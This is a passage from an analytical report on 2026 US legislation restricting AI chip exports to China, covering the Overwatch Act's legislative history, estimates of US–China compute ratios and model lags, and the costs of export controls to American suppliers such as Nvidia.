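In June, Mast tried to add a combined version to the House's defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) adopted Banks's ban on the best chips and kept Mast's joint resolution. But it left out the fast-track rules, so congressional leaders could have let the 30 days run out without scheduling a vote.

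On July 14, Banks announced that he had secured the act a place in the Senate's defense bill. The manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators had agreed to support, included the act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. *Tech* reported the next day that the administration had still not publicly stated its views on the three bills, and much of the technology industry opposed them.

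Inclusion in the package did not guarantee passage. On the same day, a Senate motion to begin debate on the defense bill failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to the war with Iran. The House rejected the first set of rules for debating its defense bill by 198 to 224, then passed the bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). House Republicans had also tied the defense bill to a disputed bill on voter eligibility.

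None of these votes was mainly about chips. An export control attached to a larger bill can stall because the parties disagree about a war, even if the control has support in both parties. It can also survive a failed vote, because negotiators can write a final text without waiting for the Senate to pass its own version. The text released in December is a new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which also contains legislation on forests and water projects.

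In November, reports about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive drew attention back to export controls. Lawmakers began pressing for at least four chip bills, and Republicans wanted to put new limits in the defense bill, a Senate aide told Reuters, as The Korea Times reported. House and Senate leaders agreed to include three of the chip bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval they needed.

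### Why it survived in 2026

The scandal helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the three bills were in the Senate package four months earlier. Huang's testimony can't explain Scott's decision either. The Business Times reported that Scott signed off before opening the hearing that day, though he already knew about the accusations that had led to it.

Early support doesn't fully explain the result either. The GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's bill, and negotiators removed it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The 2026 process differed at that last stage. On December 3, 2025, Huang was at the Capitol answering lawmakers' questions about AI as negotiators prepared to drop the GAIN AI Act. Exactly a year later, he was back at the Capitol complex under hostile questioning, possibly under oath, defending his company against suspicions of smuggling.

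The White House also had less reason to oppose new limits on chip sales than in 2025, when the GAIN AI Act threatened sales that Trump was about to approve. By December 2026, Beijing was keeping most H200s out of mainland China, Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and the administration had just tightened its own rule on rented computing. A law against selling Blackwells to China would ban sales that the administration was not allowing.

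Banks had written the bill to make this easy. In his statements, he said that the act "affirms" Trump's policy and presented the certifications as a continuation of the January rule. Between July and December, his office changed "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to "American Super Intelligence Victory Strategy," matching the term that BIS had used for its November rule.

### What one legislator can and cannot do

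Drafting is a legislator's most dependable power, because any senator can introduce a bill, and colleagues who later need a proposal quickly tend to use one that already exists. When the scandal broke in November, the Overwatch Act had been through a House committee and months of negotiation. A senator who started writing a bill that month would have had little chance of completing it before the defense bill was finished.

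Banks sits on both the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense bill, and the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. His cosponsor Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee. They could therefore argue for the measure both on the committee that controlled the defense bill and on the one that might object to the measure.

By custom, negotiators add a measure from another committee's area to the defense bill only if that committee's chairman agrees. Scott could probably have kept all three bills out by refusing, without a public vote or an explanation. Mast, also a chairman, could schedule a vote on his own bill a month after introducing it, which an ordinary member can't do.

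Banks's two attempts also show the limits of his influence. He couldn't keep the GAIN AI Act in the final text of the defense bill in 2025, although the Senate had passed a version that included it. In 2026, he couldn't get the Senate to begin debate, and the negotiated ban was shorter than the one he had proposed. Trump could also veto the bill. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and it became law only because two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him.

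Even if the bill were signed into law, Commerce would decide how closely to examine each certification. If the department wanted to approve a sale, it could accept the seller's account of its order book, as it could have under the GAIN AI Act.

Banks's statements that he "secured" the act warrant some caution, since senators have an incentive to claim credit. Mast's bill came four months before his, Warren helped lead the effort in the Senate, and Scott's approval was necessary. The record indicates that Banks shaped the ban on the best chips and kept pressing the issue after a defeat, but it doesn't show that the final text would have lacked export controls without him.

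### What changed before any vote

A bill can affect a market before it passes, because companies act on what they expect. In early November, for example, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered computing abroad. They feared that the accusations around Huang would lead Washington to restrict remote access.

The expected restriction gave them a reason to rent, and the scandal persuaded them that the restriction was coming soon. The report doesn't tie their decision specifically to the Overwatch Act. Lawmakers were also pressing for the Remote Access Security Act, and the administration could act without any of the bills, as it did within days when BIS issued its remote-access rule.

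Those who moved quickly may have gained something. Operators that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies when the rule took effect on November 19 have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A company that had 2,048 H200s by then could use them for 90 days:

$$2{,}048 \times 90 \times 24 \approx 4.4 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on comparable chips to train its V3 model. Public debate about a restriction can therefore lead companies to do some of the computing that lawmakers want to prevent earlier than planned, unless the government acts before they can sign contracts.

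Other events that autumn had different or uncertain causes:

- The jump in H200 server prices in mainland China came before the scandal forced Huang out. Beijing's import limits and expensive memory explain it better than a bill in Congress.
- Nvidia gave no reason for halting H200 shipments in November. The prospect of a law that might cancel its licenses could have been one of several.
- The forecast by the investment bank Jefferies of lost revenue for Nvidia was about the November rule, which is already in force.

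The Overwatch Act itself should cost Nvidia little revenue in the short term, since the company was selling China neither Blackwells nor H200s when negotiators released the text. It would instead cost Nvidia possible future sales. Chinese companies had a deadline to buy ahead of with the H20, but the Blackwell ban gives them no new one because they already can't legally import Blackwells.

Beijing objected early, and its complaints in July focused on harm to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing then extended its truce with Washington in November, while the bills were pending, so the threat of legislation alone had not been enough to bring back the rare-earth controls of October 2025.

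### A ban the president can't trade away

The best argument for a statute is that BIS rules have proved easy to reverse. Washington required a license for the H20 in April 2025 and signaled three months later that it would allow sales again. It issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it within six weeks as part of a trade deal. Before meeting Xi in Busan that October, Trump said they might discuss Blackwell. Under the act, he couldn't promise a sale before the ban expired unless Congress changed the law.

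Supporters also argue that compute is the advantage most worth protecting. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, cited Lin Junyang, an AI leader at Alibaba, who said America's compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours," or 10 to 100 times as large. The remark is useful evidence because it comes from a Chinese developer, though Lin's company had an interest in persuading Beijing to let it import more chips.

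Predictability is a weaker argument for this law. A data center can take three years to plan, and the act would guarantee the ban for only half that time. It would also leave BIS free to tighten its rules on weaker chips at any time, so a company planning to sell H200s would be no more certain than before. Chinese chipmakers may gain the most certainty. If ByteDance knows it can't buy Blackwell chips before mid-2028, it has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips.

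Opponents worry that thresholds written into law will become outdated. This objection is partly wrong, because BIS could still add controls if a new kind of chip fell outside the statute's definition. But BIS could not loosen the ban, even if Blackwell chips became as ordinary by 2028 as the H20 is now. An expiry date limits how long that problem can last, but also how long the ban's benefits can last.

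The April bill's test for barred chips left out memory bandwidth, the same gap that the 2023 rule had. Nvidia could have designed a new chip with the H20's low computing speed and twice its memory bandwidth, and Commerce could have licensed it after making the certifications. BIS's January rule caps bandwidth, which would normally block such a chip, but a later administration could remove the cap without asking Congress.

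The remaining objection is that a president who can't offer Blackwells has less to trade if China offers to relax its rare-earth controls. How much this matters depends on how badly Beijing wants the chips. It left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that Beijing values American chips less as a concession than Washington had assumed, although it may value Blackwells more than H200s.

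A legal limit can also help a negotiator. If Xi asks for Blackwells, Trump could answer that Congress has taken the decision out of his hands, and move on to tariffs, H200 licenses or the Affiliates Rule, where he could still make concessions. That works only while Beijing believes he couldn't get the law changed. With an 18-month ban, Chinese negotiators could also wait and raise the subject again in 2028.

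## What the controls have done to China's AI and to American firms

Supporters of the Overwatch Act call compute the American advantage most worth protecting. According to most estimates from late 2026, the United States has seven to nine times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Nvidia has more than made up for its lost Chinese sales, but many other American suppliers that lost Chinese customers because of earlier export controls had not replaced them three years later.

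### Counting the chips

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch used customs records and estimates of domestic production, so the Chinese figure includes chips made in China. The US share is about 7 times China's. Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1.

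China's share looks smaller when measured by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, down from earlier years and less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. The estimate draws on chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports, which are likely to miss smuggled chips. Customs records can reveal some of these, because the importing country may record a shipment that the exporting country does not.

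Smuggling is also the largest known source of error. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute. That leaves roughly 1.3 million from other sources. Epoch's low and high estimates for smuggling are 290,000 and 1.6 million, so China's total could be between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

Epoch's counts also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, tried to count all the compute available to Chinese firms. It still projected an American advantage of about 7 to 1 in 2027, even if Washington allowed more rentals.

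Earlier estimates relied on lists of known data centers, which are unreliable for China because it publishes little about its own. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that such data give a lower bound for China because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

Individual sites can still provide a check. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s and had cost $6.4 billion. Epoch expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028,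 about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### How many months behind

American developers have made every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. The index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Two of the tests used questions that developers could not have seen, which guards against models having memorized the answers.

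Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models on cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap is a rough guide to China's position. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same since July. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after the American model it matched.

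| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, May 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 |
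| Freedom Frequency | Leading Chinese and American developers, November 2026 | 6–9 |

Part of the spread comes from how researchers measure the lag. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model, which it beats, and four months behind the May model, which it doesn't match. A straight line between the two American scores passes 110 in March, which gives a lag of six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers the trend line because counting from the January model overstates the gap and counting from the May model understates it.

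Other measures can't be converted into months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models. A few points on a test can represent weeks or a year of progress, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

How Chinese models compare with American ones also depends on the task, as tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a comparison by the evaluator Arena. A week later, British and American government testers found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by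 a wide margin*. CAISI, the American tester, cautioned that it based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

The gap seems to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, at least for open-weight models, but it may widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, which would still be within the range of the past three years.

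### Why so little compute goes so far

The national ratio overstates the disadvantage of any one Chinese developer, because the leading developers probably don't own or use most AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab had about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

The follower also needs less. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls to a sixth each year, a lab with 3.5 times less compute can match the leader's current model after:

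$$12 \times \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 6} \approx 8.4 \text{ months}$$

If the amount falls only to a third each year, the wait is nearly 14 months. It is shorter if the follower's chip supply is growing. A 3.5-fold disadvantage should therefore produce a lag of about seven or eight months when methods improve quickly and spread between countries.

Chinese developers can save more by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer saves because the American company has already paid for the experiments that taught its model to answer well. The new model will be best at the kinds of tasks in the collected answers, so it can be strong on common work and weaker on unusual problems. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's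 weak results on software flaws. Distillation also makes Chinese progress depend partly on access that American companies can restrict, and Ahmed named a crackdown on it among the pressures on Chinese labs.

More compute speeds up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimated that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

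The shortage has a larger effect on how much AI a country can use than on how good its models are. If the United States had nine units of compute and China had one, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for serving users and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The two countries could have equally good models while American companies ran 17 times as much AI for customers or the military.

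Publishing a model's weights partly gets around this limit, because foreign companies can run the model on their own chips, but it earns the developer much less. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies had about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese prices are also low. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Low revenue makes it harder to pay for more chips, even when someone is willing to sell them.

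### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have made few public statements about compute, and most of the speakers have something to gain. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, which wanted to import chips, described America's huge advantage. In August 2025, an executive at Huawei, which sells an alternative to American chips, said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

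Leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, may be more candid. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a detailed transcript in which he discussed his company's computing resources and compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's GB300. The same newsletter examined a claim by Meituan, best known for food delivery, that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is true, large-scale training on domestic hardware is no longer limited to Huawei and a few specialist developers.

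Chinese companies' behavior is better evidence. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after trying to train on Ascend chips, and its competitors ordered H200s and rented Blackwells abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the preference for Nvidia largely to software, because the programs developers need to use Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented. Companies can still train on Chinese chips, but they need more engineers and time.

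Chinese AI companies are short of capital as well as chips. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan listed limited access to compute and capital among the reasons that they concentrate on efficient models, wider adoption and robots. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion, according to AI Index figures cited by Caixin Global. With much more money to spend, American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones even without export controls.

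### What is known about military use

BIS justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing China's military use of advanced computing, but there is little public evidence of what the Chinese military has done with restricted chips. Most of the evidence concerns who obtained them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which Nvidia's chips probably reached Chinese users, including purchases by universities.

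Some Chinese universities do military research, so a chip purchase by one is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that anyone used the chips to design a weapon. Similarly, the US Justice Department says one of Shuwei Shao's companies makes parts for missiles and radar, but prosecutors haven't publicly said that the servers he allegedly helped smuggle were used for that work.

The lack of evidence also does little to rule out military use, because a military would keep such work secret and the same chip can run both language models and missile simulations. A chip shortage alone is unlikely to stop a military laboratory, because the state can give it priority and it may need only hundreds or thousands of chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands a leading AI developer needs. The controls probably do more to limit how widely the Chinese military can use AI than to keep any particular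 project from getting chips.

### The suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The $130 billion loss that critics of the GAIN AI Act cited comes from a New York Fed study of restrictions on named Chinese buyers. In that study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected every addition of a Chinese organization to three BIS lists, including the Entity List. They then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to those organizations.

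To measure the effect on share prices, the economists predicted each supplier's returns from how its shares had previously moved with the wider market, then compared the predictions with actual returns around the announcement. The sample covered 250 such events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. Over the 20 trading days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than predicted, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average supplier. Multiplying by 156 gives the total of about $130 billion.

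A second part of the study compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. There was no significant drop in capital spending, which suggests the suppliers still expected to grow.

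Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50–75% more of these relationships than similar companies did, perhaps because they feared that these customers would resell the goods to a listed firm or be listed themselves. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or in allied countries to replace the ones they lost.

The listed Chinese companies adapted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Foreign companies that already sold to them gained revenue. The study gives the example of ASML, which sold more to Chinese customers for several years until the Netherlands added its own restrictions. When allies don't join, an export control can reduce American companies' sales without denying the buyer much.

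The main version of the annual comparison leaves out the 17 of 156 cases in which a company's share price reacted more to a later listing than to the first. Leaving them out could exaggerate the average harm, though including them gave similar but less precise results. The market loss reflects investors' lower estimates of future profits, so it should not be added to the lost revenue as a separate cost.

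In a later paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, three of the same economists, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds invested in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, and that the funds' managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China. An export control can thus raise the cost of capital even for exporters it doesn't cover.

None of these studies compares the costs with the gains in national security. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad semiconductor restrictions could leave the restricting country better off, once the model accounts for the technology that a rival learns from trade. Restrictions could therefore cost a country's suppliers billions and still be worthwhile, but this conclusion depends on assumptions about how much the rival would have learned.

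### Why Nvidia escaped

Nvidia fared very differently from the average supplier. In the quarter to July 2025, its revenue from data-center computing products fell by 1% from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, Geopolitechs reported. H20 sales dropped by $4 billion, so sales of its other data-center computing products must have risen by about $3.7 billion. Nvidia also sold $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, although it had told investors that the chip had no market outside the country.

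In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion, 2.6 times its revenue in the quarter when Washington restricted the H20. The $8 billion of H20s it had once expected to sell in a quarter would have been 7% of the October 2026 total.

Nvidia's loss is larger than it looks if the company could have made enough chips for everyone. China provided 13% of its revenue in the fiscal year before the H20 restriction. The same share of revenue in the October 2026 quarter would be about $15 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in China. During a shortage, though, most of the extra chips sent there would have come out of other customers' orders.

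The Fed study is therefore a poor guide to Nvidia in 2026, but a better one to suppliers whose products are not scarce. If a company that makes testing equipment or ordinary components loses a Chinese customer, it can't count on selling those goods to an American data center instead.

### Time bought or a rival built

Rhodium traces much of the dispute over controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI systems can soon design their successors without human help, the country with the most compute might gain a lead that others can't close. In that case, slowing China for two years would justify a great deal of lost revenue. If AI keeps improving gradually, the lead will matter less, and a stronger Chinese chip industry could outlast any benefit from the controls.

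In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that America's task was largely "to avoid squandering our advantage." Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance. Neither is neutral, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Huang wants to sell to them.

The case for controls holds only if China would have had much more compute without them, and there is fairly good evidence that it would have. China accounted for as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-center revenue before the 2023 revision. If China had received a quarter of the world's AI compute since 2022, with the increase coming out of America's share, the United States would now have a little over twice as much compute as China instead of seven times as much. This is a rough upper estimate of the controls' effect, because stockpiling had inflated China's share of Nvidia's revenue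 and American spending has since risen sharply.

Forecasts of what China would gain from looser export rules also assume that Beijing will let the chips in. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have more than doubled China's computing power from the end of 2025, which Epoch's figures imply was roughly two million H100 equivalents. But Beijing was keeping most H200s out of the mainland.

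It is harder to show that the controls held back Chinese models. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no baseline from before them. The lag has not grown steadily as the controls tightened. Without the controls, the lag might have disappeared, or distillation and better methods might have kept it at about seven months anyway.

Opponents of the controls have to show that, without them, Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips and Huawei would have stayed weaker. The Fed study found that Chinese companies turned to domestic suppliers after BIS listed them, which supports the first claim. But Beijing was already subsidizing its chip industry, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia has also kept growing, so the loss of Chinese revenue is unlikely to have left its research short of money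 so far.

Rhodium projected the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2030 under two scenarios. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the tighter one, Washington cracks down on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
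| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 17 times | 5 times |

Tighter controls widen the gap in both columns, and by far more if Chinese production grows slowly. But opponents say that the controls cause faster growth. If they are right, a looser policy would lead to slow growth and a tighter one to fast growth. The gap is fivefold in both cases, so Washington would have given up the revenue without widening it.

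That much growth looks unlikely for the next few years because memory is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China makes in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The opponents' argument is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese memory makers and toolmakers will have had time to benefit from the demand that the controls created.

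The case for tighter controls therefore depends largely on which years matter most. Rhodium expects them to give America a 12 to 1 advantage in 2027, compared with 7 to 1 under the looser policy. Anyone who expects self-improving AI before 2028 has good reason to want that larger lead, whatever happens to Huawei later. But those who expect progress to take decades should care more about who makes the chips in 2035, and no estimate yet extends to that year.
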